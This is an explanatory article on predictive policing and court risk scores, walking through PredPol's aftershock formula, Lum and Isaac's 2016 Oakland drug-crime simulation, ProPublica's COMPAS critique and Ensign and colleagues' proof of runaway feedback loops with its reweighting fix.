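# Predictive policing and criminal risk scores: what the 2016 critiques showed about bias in machine learning

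## What were police and courts trying to predict?

Predictive policing uses statistical models and police records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit or suffer it. Criminal risk scores, used in court, rank defendants by their estimated chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed hearing. Both spread through the United States in the years before 2016, when two pieces of work made them the standard example of bias in machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Kristian Lum, a statistician, and William Isaac, a political scientist, ran a published patrol-forecasting method on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores that a program called COMPAS gave to people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with the charges those people faced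 over the next two years.

### Places, people and defendants

According to a 2026 review of the field by R Street, a think tank, the term "predictive policing" caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on crime forecasts. A 2013 guide from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, listed four things police might want to predict: where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a crime already recorded. The last is more detective work than forecasting, and in practice the field split into two kinds of prediction. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will enter police records, so commanders can direct patrols there. Person-based prediction scores individuals on their chance of committing or suffering a crime.

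The best-known place-based product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It used the type, place and time of past crimes to produce a map of boxes roughly 500 feet across. Its method came from earthquake science, and each crime briefly raised the forecast for its area. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how, each day, the program estimates the next day's crime rate for every box and flags the boxes with the highest rates as hot spots for extra patrol.

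Officers decide what to do when they patrol the box. *Police are using software to predict crime* (Jouvenal, 2016) describes a Los Angeles sergeant visiting a spot where the software had predicted a car theft or burglary that morning. He looked over a line of run-down RVs in which homeless people were living, woke a man asleep in a pickup truck and tapped on the side of a plywood shack. The forecast gave him no power to arrest anybody. The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing* (2010) reports that Sean Malinowski, a lieutenant in the same force, had made that point at a federal symposium in 2009, saying police "still must have probable cause". However, a forecast can still influence whom officers approach.

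*Stuck in a Pattern*, a 2016 survey by the technology-policy group Upturn, found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest police forces had used a predictive system and at least 11 more were exploring one. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reported that the software cost from $20,000 a year to as much as $100,000 for larger cities. Chicago ran the most notorious person-based system, a "heat list" built on arrest data. A police commander could visit people on the list to warn them.

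Courts wanted forecasts about people whom the police had already arrested. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS in 2004, which uses a proprietary formula to turn a long questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile* lists 137 items and an interview, which together take about an hour and cover subjects from criminal history and the current charge to family, friends, housing and recreation. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) defines 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high on the scale for missed court dates. *Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, reported that Broward County used the scores when setting bond amounts. In nine states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, judges saw some kind of risk assessment at sentencing.

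The Public Safety Assessment is much shorter. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, built it for a single decision, whether to release or detain someone before trial. It uses nine factors, covering age, the current charge, past convictions and missed court dates, to produce one score for the chance of a new crime, another for the chance of failing to appear, and a flag for people at elevated risk of violence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) reports that the tool is based on 1.5 million case records. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives lower figures, about 750,000 cases for building it and 500,000 for checking it. Dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states, had the tool by October 2015, according to Arnold Ventures' *Laura and John Arnold Foundation Launches PSA to Improve Risk-Based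 Decision-Making* (2015).

### Why chiefs and reformers wanted forecasts

Police chiefs argued that prediction would help them cope with limited resources. *Predictive Policing* (Beck and McCue, 2009), an article for the magazine Police Chief, began with budget cuts and departments having to "do more with less". Its model was Walmart, which had learned from its sales data that a storm forecast raises demand for duct tape, bottled water and strawberry Pop-Tarts, and could stock its shelves to match. At the 2009 symposium, George Gascón, chief in San Francisco, said prediction would "put cops at the right place at the right time" for less money.

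One showpiece was Richmond, Virginia, where police studied past New Year's Eve gunfire, posted officers at the likely spots on the last night of 2003, and saw random gunfire fall by 47 percent. Tom Casady, the chief in Lincoln, Nebraska, called this "pretty basic stuff" that police had been doing for years. The result comes from one city on one night, with no comparison city, so it is weak evidence that the deployment caused the drop.

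The better argument was that crime clusters. Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues, in *Crime concentrations at micro places*, reviewed 47 papers and found that, in the median estimate, half of all crime fell on 4.5 percent of streets and a quarter on 1.25 percent. If a force can patrol only a few streets closely, it makes sense to pick those. But Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, point out that part of the clustering can be mechanical. In a city of 10,000 street segments, 100 crimes can touch at most 1 percent of the segments, even if they fall at random. A much-cited early result from Minneapolis, repeated in *Predictive Crime Mapping*, is that 3.3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of the calls for service. The number of calls is close to the number of crimes only if people everywhere are equally ready to call.

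In the courts, the complaints were about how judges decided whom to release before trial and about money bail. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Developing a National Model for Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (2013) objected that judges made most release decisions subjectively, without data. Judges who go by instinct can treat similar defendants differently, and they don't have to put a number on the risk. Under money bail, a court sets the sum a defendant must pay to go home, and those who cannot pay wait in jail. Rebecca Berch, chief justice of Arizona, said in Arnold Ventures' *Laura and John Arnold Foundation Announces New Pilot Sites* that people who are no threat and will turn up for trial "should not remain in jail simply because they cannot afford bail".

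Reformers had a model in Washington, D.C., where a public agency assesses and supervises defendants. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *State of Pretrial Justice in America* (2017) reports that 89 percent of people released there before trial were not arrested on new charges while their cases were pending, and 98 percent were not arrested for a violent crime. But the agency worked around the clock on a large budget, so the assessments alone may not explain the result. The Arnold Foundation's early results from Charlotte, North Carolina, are also hard to attribute to risk scores. The jail population there fell by 20 percent, but that figure counts from when the city began preparing to use the tool, so some of the fall may have come before any judge saw a score.

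The people selling prediction saw themselves as reformers, and many expected data to make the system fairer. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) describes their hope that "objective data" would let agencies overcome historical inequalities, and then criticizes the word "objective".

### What is in a police record

Nobody has a complete list of crimes. Recorded crime includes only the offences that police learned about and wrote down. The United States therefore measures crime in two ways, as *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) explains. One programme collects data on incidents from law enforcement agencies. The other, the National Crime Victimization Survey, asks a sample of households about the crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police.

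*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) to estimate that police learned of about 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes. The share was 75 percent for car theft, 41 percent for burglary and 25 percent for other household theft. Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisal, others because they expect no help or think the matter too trivial. The survey's totals are also only estimates. In 2024 the government ran an old and a new questionnaire side by side, each on about half the usual sample. The old one gave an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations for the year, and the new one gave 8.2 million, according to Truman and Tapp (2026) in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. The smaller samples may account for some of that difference.

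Crimes enter police records in two ways. A reported incident is a crime that police recorded because a victim or witness told them about it. In Coral Springs, Florida, in 2014, two 18-year-olds picked up an unlocked bicycle and scooter, tried to ride them, and dropped them when a woman ran out shouting that they belonged to her child. A neighbour had already called the police, who arrested both for burglary and petty theft. A discovered incident is a crime that police recorded because an officer saw it, such as when a patrol comes across someone smoking marijuana.

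The incidents police discover depend on where officers are sent. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed strategy. Arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while arrests by the housing police rose from none in 1994 to 3,769 in 2003. Public marijuana smoking is unlikely to have increased twentyfold and moved from the subway to the housing projects, so a program trained on these records would have learned where the police had gone.

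Reported incidents depend less on patrols and more on who is willing to call the police. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 percent increase in officers per head was associated with a rise of about 1.5 percent in the rate at which people reported household thefts. He also cites a Milwaukee study that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Lum and Isaac concede that callers may be a bigger source of distortion than patrols. They write that the balance between the two is unknown and likely to vary with the type of crime.

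Court risk scores also depend on police activity, though less directly. They use a defendant's criminal history to estimate the chance of a new arrest, and police activity affects both.

These problems were already known in 2009. Craig Uchida, a consultant to police agencies, told the symposium that nobody knew how "reliable, valid and clean" police data were, and he asked for oversight of how forces collect them. Cleaning the data corrects entry errors, but it cannot add crimes that no officer saw and nobody reported.

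### Two senses of bias

To a statistician, a sample is biased when it systematically misrepresents the population it came from. Lum and Isaac give the example of Google Flu Trends, whose estimates of influenza from web searches were consistently too high from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related queries to users who did not have flu. The data were biased, but nobody was treated unjustly. In everyday speech, bias means unjust treatment, as when people fare worse because they are Black or poor. That can happen even with perfect data. A police force with a complete list of every crime in the city could still choose to stop only Black drivers.

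Lum and Isaac start with bias in the statistical sense and end with bias in the everyday sense. They argue that police records over-represent certain neighbourhoods, so a model that learns from the records will send more officers there. Heavy policing causes harms, including worse mental and physical health and more opportunities for police violence. When those harms are out of proportion to the level of crime, they conclude, "this amounts to discriminatory policy". The claim about records can be tested by comparing them with a survey. The claim about harms depends on what officers do once they reach the area the model flagged and on how much policing the residents want, and crime databases don't record either.

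ProPublica based its argument on two kinds of error. A false positive is a person labeled high risk for whom the predicted event does not occur. A false negative is a person labeled low risk for whom it does. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the event occurs.

Angwin and colleagues opened their article with one mistake of each kind. Brisha Borden, one of the teenagers in Coral Springs, is Black and scored 8; two years later she had no new charges. Vernon Prater, a white man of 41 with armed robberies on his record, scored 3 after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools, and later broke into a warehouse and stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Two cases prove nothing about a formula that scored more than 7,000 people in the county, since any forecast will make both kinds of mistake. ProPublica based its charge of bias on how often each kind was made about Black and white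 defendants, and base rates strongly affect that comparison.

### The year 2016

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned that criminal risk scores might be adding to "unwarranted and unjust disparities" and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. When the commission did not, ProPublica decided to study them itself.

- **23 May 2016.** ProPublica published *Machine Bias*.
- **July 2016.** In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores at sentencing, within limits.
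- **31 August 2016.** The American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and other groups issued a joint statement on predictive policing, as The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016) records. Upturn released its survey the same day.
- **10 October 2016.** Lum and Isaac published their Oakland study in *Significance*, a magazine of the Royal Statistical Society. The magazine was still preparing the issue when the August statement came out, and Significance's *A failure of prediction* (2016), a preview of the issue, remarked on how many of the same points the groups had made.

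## What did Lum and Isaac show about Oakland?

Lum and Isaac could run PredPol's forecasts without the company's help because Mohler, Short and colleagues had published the full equation in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The paper's co-authors included two PredPol founders, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, and Sean Malinowski of the Los Angeles police. Lum and Isaac applied the equation to a public file of drug crimes recorded in Oakland. They compared the records with an estimate of where people there used drugs, ran the forecasts for every day of 2011, and then ran them again assuming that extra patrols would find more crime. The study is a simulation, so no officer ever followed these forecasts, and some parts of it rest on firmer evidence than others.

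### The aftershock model

For each box on the map, 150 metres on a side, the model gives a forecast rate, meaning the number of crimes per day that police can expect to record there:

forecast rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω · exp(−ω × days since the crime)

The baseline, μ, is the box's usual crime rate, which Mohler and colleagues estimated from the previous 365 days of records. Each past crime adds a temporary rise, the aftershock. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off over all the days that follow, and ω determines how fast the effect fades.

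As an illustration with round numbers, a box might have a baseline of 0.05 crimes a day, with θ at 0.5 and ω at 0.2. A new crime immediately adds θω, or 0.1, to the forecast, and that addition shrinks by about 18 percent a day. If the box had one crime yesterday and another five days ago, yesterday's crime adds 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or 0.082, and the older one adds 0.1 × exp(−1), or 0.037. The forecast is therefore 0.05 + 0.082 + 0.037, or about 0.17, compared with 0.05 for a box with the same baseline and no recent crime. If police record no more crimes in the first box for ten days, its forecast falls to about 0.07.

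The program estimates μ, θ and ω from the records. It starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each recorded crime was set off by an earlier one, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the three numbers, and repeats until they stop changing. For a new crime in the busy box today, it would calculate a probability of about 30 percent (0.05 out of 0.17) that the crime belonged to the baseline, 49 percent that yesterday's crime had set it off, and roughly 22 percent that the older crime had. In the Los Angeles trial, the software redid these calculations at four each morning and gave officers a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates in each police division.

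Every number in the formula comes from police records, and the formula has no term for how closely officers watched a box. If people commit ten drug offences a month in each of two boxes, but police record five in one and one in the other, the model will treat the first box as having five times as much crime.

How much a small error matters depends on where a box ranks. A box in 21st place gets no extra patrol, even if its forecast is only slightly lower than that of the box in 20th. Brantingham observes in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* that a box at the top of the list could lose many crimes from its record and still keep its place, but a small error can move a box across the cut-off.

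### Drug records and drug use

To check whether police records misrepresent crime, Lum and Isaac needed another measure of crime, and for most offences nobody has one for individual city blocks. Drug use is an exception because health researchers ask people about it directly. Lum and Isaac used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which Americans reported their recent use of illegal drugs, to find how drug use varies with demographic characteristics. They then applied those patterns to a synthetic population of Oakland, a list of made-up residents placed around the city so that the mix of people in each area matches the census, and estimated how many drug users lived in each box.

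For police data, Lum and Isaac used crime reports that members of OpenOakland, a volunteer group, had collected and put online. The reports went back to 2007, and they took those from 2010 and 2011 to match the dates of the census and the drug survey.

The two maps looked very different. Police had recorded drug crime mostly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and poor areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other neighbourhoods, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The estimated drug users lived all over the city. Isaac notes that there were more of them along International Boulevard, but he attributes most of the variation to population density. The estimated rate of use was fairly even.

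Some of that evenness comes from the method. The survey is national, so the estimate assumes that Oakland residents use drugs about as much as similar people elsewhere. If buyers from across the city gathered on one street corner, the map would not show it. The map also shows the number of users, while police record offences, and someone who uses drugs daily commits far more offences than someone who uses them twice a year.

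Still, ordinary errors in the estimate cannot explain such a large gap. Even if drug use in the two clusters were ten times as high as elsewhere, police records would overstate the difference by a factor of 20.

What the maps cannot show is how far patrols, arrest practices or residents' calls account for the lopsided records.

### A year of forecasts

Lum and Isaac next ran the aftershock model as a police force might have. In *To predict and serve?*, the model forecast each day's drug crime from the previous six months of records and flagged the boxes with the highest rates. In this run they left the police records unaltered, in effect assuming that sending a patrol to a box does not increase the crime recorded there.

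The flagged boxes were almost all in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, where police had already recorded most of their drug crime. Over the year, police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. They would also have targeted low-income households at a higher rate than wealthier ones. Estimated drug use, based on the drug survey, was roughly equal across racial groups.

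The ratio of 200 compares neighbourhoods, whereas the ratio of two compares racial groups across the whole city. Many Black residents live outside the two clusters and some white residents live inside them, so the groups differ much less than the neighbourhoods do. A person counts as "targeted" here if police following the forecasts would have patrolled the area where that person lives. Lum and Isaac did not estimate how many people officers would have stopped, searched or arrested.

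This is the strongest part of the study because it uses real records and a published formula. It relies on the estimate of drug use only for the claim that the targeting was disproportionate. It is also less surprising than it may sound, since a model that ranks places by their recorded drug crime will pick the places with the most of it. "The algorithm did exactly what we asked," Lum told Science News. She and Isaac were then working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, she wrote that any reasonable model would have produced very similar predictions from the same data.

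Leaving out race did not prevent a racial disparity in Oakland, because the places with the most drug records were also places where few white people lived. This undercuts a sales claim by PredPol, which used no data on race. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, the company maintained that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

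Lum and Isaac's study does not show whether the software would have made policing in Oakland more unequal, because it has no figures for the patrols that commanders would have ordered without it. The map of forecasts closely resembled the map of actual drug arrests, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, so the forecasts might have kept patrols where they were. Isaac told Mic that police departments basically used such software to validate their own decisions. An ordinary map of past crimes might also have led to the same disparity. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore for *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They found that ordinary hot-spot maps had similar problems and that in some runs the bias went towards over-policing white neighbourhoods,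 so Oakland's ratios should not be read as a general property of the software.

The usual test of a forecast would not have revealed the problem. Mohler and colleagues counted a prediction as a success when police recorded a crime inside a flagged box. The Oakland forecasts might well have scored highly, since they pointed to places where police kept recording drug crime. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's summary of the study, says that the algorithm "would have failed" if Oakland had used it. She means that it would have given police no new insight into drug use and would have sent them back to the places they were already over-policing.

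### When patrols find more crime

Lum and Isaac then dropped the assumption that patrols have no effect on the records. Whenever the model flagged a box, they raised the drug crime recorded there by 20 percent and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. This made the gap between the predicted rates in flagged boxes and in the rest of the city wider than it had been with the unaltered records. They called this "selection bias meets confirmation bias".

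This happens because an extra record raises the box's forecast for the next few days through the formula's aftershock term, and raises its baseline for the six months the record stays in the file. Both effects make the model more likely to flag the box again, and each time it does, the simulation adds more records. A box that the model never flags gets no extra records, even if its residents use drugs just as much.

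Mic describes the 20 percent as a jump in reported crime, while Isaac describes it as the chance, on any given day, that police discover additional crime in a flagged box. These readings could give very different results. In the worked example, each baseline crime sets off half a crime on average, which sets off a quarter of a crime, and so on, so the box has a long-run average of 0.1 recorded crimes a day. A 20 percent rise would bring that to 0.12, while a 20 percent daily chance of one extra crime would bring it to 0.3.

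Under either description, the number is an assumption. Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols raise recorded drug crime and worked out what would follow. They did not observe any patrols or measure how much extra crime the patrols recorded. Their assumption is plausible for drug possession, which police mostly learn about by coming across it. The surge in New York's marijuana arrests shows how much the records can change when police change their strategy.

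But patrols can also deter crime. If dealers leave a corner when a police car parks there, recorded crime in that box may fall, and the loop would weaken or even reverse. The aftershock model doesn't account for this, although PredPol's founders reported that patrols guided by its forecasts reduced crime in their Los Angeles trial.

Lum argues in the HRDAG answers that this part of the study would hold even if the original records were perfectly representative, because the patrols would make the new records unrepresentative. That is right if patrols raise recorded crime and police use the new records without correcting for the increase. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) later used Lum and Isaac's version of PredPol and proved, for a simplified city, how such a loop can run away.

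### "PredPol does not predict drug crime"

PredPol's main answer was that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company left out drug offences because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The technology site Motherboard reported that PredPol also left out arrests, and Malinowski said this was to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy". So the company largely agreed with Lum and Isaac about what would happen if somebody fed such data into the model, but denied that anybody was doing so.

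Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who had himself warned about racial bias in predictive policing, raised the same objection in *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal. He was responding to a New York Times article by Bärí Williams, who had read about the study and wondered whether she could let her son run ahead of her on the way to his barbershop in Oakland. Ferguson thought her fear was honest but the example "slightly misleading". He wrote that PredPol used neither drug crimes nor arrests, and that Oakland did not use PredPol. He worried that imprecise criticism would make good arguments too easy to defeat, and he thought Chicago's heat list, which did use arrests, was the more urgent problem.

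Lum and Isaac answered in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. They had chosen drug crime because health surveys gave them something to compare the police records with. For property crime or violent crime, a comparison is much harder to find. They also argued that governments and vendors were less reluctant to forecast drug crime than PredPol's statement suggested:

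- A forecasting contest run by the National Institute of Justice, with more than $1.2 million in prizes, included a category of street crime that covered drugs, gambling and prostitution. A team led by Mohler won several prizes.
- The city of Hamden, Connecticut, had asked vendors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime.
- Police in Kent, England, had used PredPol to forecast nuisance crimes, which also depend heavily on officers' discretion, and the software kept suggesting the same places.

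Isaac adds that in emails with the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among "the crimes we predict."

The emails show that the company's lobbyist was willing to sell forecasts of drug crime, but not that any police force used them. The Kent example is stronger evidence because police there did use the software on a type of offence that officers often discover themselves.

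Lum and Isaac had a good reason to study drug crime, because they needed a comparison, but that choice limits what their study can show, since police discover most drug possession themselves. Brantingham accepts that simulations have shown bias can grow in the "hypothetical case" of Oakland, but he argues that police learn about most property crime from the public. Victims' reports can be biased too, and Lum and Isaac are right that any model trained on them will learn those biases, but the Oakland study did not measure them. Its ratios of 2 and 1.5 come from drug records, so we can't use them to estimate how large the disparity would be in forecasts of burglary or car theft.

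### Arrests, reports and homes

MacDonald also countered that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests. He told Oakland North that he considered crime reports more objective because police can arrest somebody for a drug offence and release them without charge.

This was partly a misunderstanding, and Lum and Isaac had contributed to it by simplifying their description of the data for a general audience and a strict word limit. The Oakland file contained all recorded drug incidents, including reports that did not lead to an arrest or a citation. Lum also pointed out that for crime reports to be representative while arrests were not, police would have to know equally well about drug crime in every neighbourhood and then arrest people for it only in the poor, non-white ones.

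That is a good answer for drug crime. But PredPol's files contained mostly reported incidents, while the Oakland drug file probably contained many that police discovered themselves, which depend more on where police patrol.

Another objection was that the map of drug use places drug users at their homes, when people also use drugs in parks, cars and nightclubs. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65 percent of the Oakland incidents involved possession. The rest involved selling or distribution, which is less likely to happen near a person's home.

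This reply is only partly convincing. The two studies she cites on where people use drugs cover blunt smokers and young women starting heroin, so they may not describe drug users in general. Possession is also not tied to the home, since somebody who carries drugs across the city commits the offence all the way. If most drug use does happen indoors, patrols will mainly find people who use drugs outside, so somebody with a private place to smoke is less likely to end up in police records than somebody who smokes on the pavement, even if officers patrol both streets equally. Some of the difference between the two maps may therefore come from differences in housing.

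This objection matters less for the rest of the study. The forecasts for 2011 and the run with 20 percent more crime used only police records, so the flagged boxes would have been the same with a different map of drug use, or without one. But Lum and Isaac do need the map to claim that the forecasts targeted Black residents out of proportion to their drug use.

### Oakland did not buy the software

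Oakland did not deploy PredPol, though some online accounts say it did. Mic, which covered the study in October 2016, reported that the city was not using the program. The Markup later noted that the study "did not involve actual predictions", meaning that Lum and Isaac ran the published formula themselves rather than examining forecasts that PredPol had supplied to a police force.

Oakland had come close to buying PredPol. According to Motherboard, Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, learned about the software at a conference for police chiefs in the autumn of 2014. The department was short of officers and money, and in January 2015 he persuaded the mayor, Libby Schaaf, to set aside $150,000 for it over two years. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, who had grown up in Oakland and served in its police for 25 years, disagreed. He worried that the software would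 put certain neighbourhoods under disproportionate scrutiny and damage the public's trust.

By April 2015, Birch had come to agree with Figueroa and had withdrawn his request. He then found a sheet of paper tacked to his office wall that read "I told you so!" Birch still thought that predictive policing might reduce crime, but he had decided that its unintended consequences, including more disproportionate stops of Black and Hispanic people, would outweigh that benefit. He decided this about 18 months before Lum and Isaac published their study, so their results cannot have been the reason.

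The budget may have caused some of the confusion. In November 2016, Oakland North found that the city's 2016–17 budget still included $75,000 for predictive policing software. Brian Hofer, chair of the city's privacy commission, confirmed that the city had not acquired the program but said its position could change within a year. Lum and Isaac later wrote in The Appeal that the police department had "canceled the contract", citing Motherboard, which had reported only that Birch withdrew his request for funding. In January 2021, Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibited the city from using predictive policing technology.

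## How does a feedback loop run away?

Lum and Isaac had to assume how much extra crime a patrol would record. They simulated only a single year, which showed a feedback loop starting but could not show where it would end. Ensign and colleagues proved where such a loop ends in an imaginary city with one police officer and two areas. They wrote the paper in 2017 and published it in 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

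### One officer and an urn

The officer patrols one area a day. Balls in an urn represent the crime records, red for each incident in area A and blue for each incident in area B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. An area with 60 percent of the balls therefore has a 60 percent chance of getting the next patrol.

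Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn and have studied it since the 1920s, so Ensign and colleagues could use existing theorems about how the mix of colours changes.

In this city, if the true crime rate in an area is 10 percent, the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits. The officer is equally observant in both areas and has no prejudice against the people in either. Patrols do not prevent any crime. Any problem must therefore come from how the department uses its records.

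### Equal crime, unequal patrols

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so that an even split of patrols would be right. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and the first crime is equally likely to add either color. If it adds a red ball, the urn holds two red and one blue, so the next addition has a two-thirds chance of being red. The chance that the first two additions are both red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both are blue is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. Every split remains equally likely as more balls are added, so 100 additions are as likely to be all red as to be 50 red and 50 blue.

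The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Two identical areas could end up with 90 percent and 10 percent of the patrols because of who happened to be caught in the first few weeks.

When a department has a longer record, the outcome is less random and depends more on that record. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and blue balls. Ensign and colleagues took their starting numbers from the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents. With those numbers, the first area's share of patrols settles permanently near 62 percent, even though the areas have equal crime. In 95 runs out of 100, the share ends up between about 59 and 65 percent.

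This happens because each new ball, on average, leaves the mix unchanged. If 62 percent of the balls are red, the officer spends 62 percent of days in area A and finds 62 percent of the new crimes there. A commander who checked the forecast against the new records would find that they match exactly.

"Runaway" is not quite the word for this, since the first area's share doesn't grow. The old imbalance just never goes away.

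### A small difference takes every patrol

The share of patrols does run away when one area has more crime than the other. Suppose the officer finds crime on 11 percent of visits to area A and 10 percent of visits to area B. Splitting patrols in proportion to crime would give A about 52 percent of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that A will eventually get all the patrols, whatever the urn contained at the start.

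The two colours grow like two bank accounts, one paying 11 percent interest and the other 10 percent. The first balance will eventually become far larger than the second, even if it started out smaller.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the number of red balls has to grow about 31 billion-fold before A gets 90 percent of the patrols. With one patrol a day, that would take longer than the age of the universe. If A had twice as much crime as B, an 81-fold increase would be enough. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the first few years in two areas with nearly equal crime, where the starting record would matter much more. The danger is greater where crime rates differ more, because the loop can turn a moderate difference in crime into a large difference in patrols soon enough to matter to residents.

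### Adding residents' reports

Police forces rely on residents' reports as well as what officers find. In the last version of the model, residents of both areas report crimes every day, whether or not the officer is there. The department gives discovered incidents a weight *w_d* and reported incidents a weight *w_r*, and the two weights add up to 1.

Call the daily crime rate *b* in the busier area and *q* in the quieter one, and let *s* be the busier area's long-run share of patrols. The share stops changing when new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones:

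s = b(w_d·s + w_r) / [b(w_d·s + w_r) + q(w_d·(1 − s) + w_r)]

The top line is what the busier area adds to the records on an average day. Its reports arrive every day, but its discoveries arrive only on the days when it has the officer, which is why *s* appears beside *w_d*. Solving for *s* gives

s = [√(k² + 4·w_d·w_r·b·(b − q)) − k] / [2·w_d·(b − q)], where k = w_r(b + q) − w_d(b − q)

Ensign and colleagues used daily drug-crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82 for Oakland's two busiest areas. With equal weights of 0.5, *k* is 2.82, the square root is 3.34, and *s* is 0.599. The busier area therefore gets about 60 percent of the patrols, although it has 56.7 percent of the crime (3.69 out of 6.51).

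An error of three percentage points is much less alarming than the quieter area losing every patrol. Reports keep arriving from that area, so it can never drop out of the records. The reports also remove the influence of the starting balls. If the two areas had equal crime, even a small weight on reports would eventually bring the split back to half and half.

The size of the remaining error depends on how much weight the department gives to crime reports. If reports get only a tenth of the weight, the busier area ends up with 78 percent of the patrols. If the department uses reports alone, the area gets the correct 56.7 percent. This supports PredPol's argument for using crime reports, but only to the extent that victims in both areas are equally likely to call the police, an assumption built into the model.

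### Throwing some discoveries away

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the incidents that officers discover, and they discard a larger share in the area with more patrols. With two areas, they keep each incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

Suppose the busier Oakland area gets 60 percent of the patrols. Its officers find 0.6 × 3.69 crimes on an average day, and the department keeps 40 percent of them, or 0.89. Officers in the quieter area find 0.4 × 2.82 crimes, and the department keeps 60 percent of them, or 0.68. The busier area therefore supplies 0.89 of the 1.57 new records, or 56.7 percent, which is its true share of the crime. The share is the same for any other split of the patrols, as long as both areas get some.

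Survey researchers use the same idea. If a pollster is more likely to interview people in cities than in villages, each villager's answer must count for more. The standard method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each answer by the person's probability of being sampled. In Oakland, a discovery in the area with 60 percent of the patrols would count as 1/0.6, or 1.67 crimes, and one in the other area as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The ratio of these weights is two to three, the same as the ratio of the shares of discoveries the department keeps from the two areas, 40 and 60 percent.

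The correction changes only the data that go into a program, so a police force could apply it without seeing the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published method in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The feedback loop appeared there too, so it is not limited to urn models, and filtering the discoveries stopped it from running away. Because the crime was simulated, the test could not show whether the correction would work with real patrols.

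To use the correction, a real police force would have to know the probability that it sent a patrol to each box. PredPol picks boxes strictly by rank, so a low-ranked box has no chance of a patrol and produces no discoveries to weight. The force would have to send some patrols to low-ranked boxes too.

### Patrols, discoveries and a fair share

Assuming that patrols are proportional to past counts makes the feedback loop milder than it would be with most software. If the department always sent its officer to the area with the higher count, the area with 609 incidents would get every patrol from the first day. It would keep them even if the other area had ten times as much crime, since no officer would be there to find it. Including reported crimes in the counts would help, but less than in the urn model. If reports and discoveries had equal weight, the second area could catch up only if it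 had more than twice as much crime as the first.

The urn also keeps every ball forever, whereas PredPol's baseline covers a year. Deleting old records can, on its own, make the problem worse. If the department used only discovered incidents and removed the oldest ball each time it added a new one, the mix of colours would not settle, even if two areas had equal crime. It would wander until one colour disappeared, and the officer would never visit that colour's area again.

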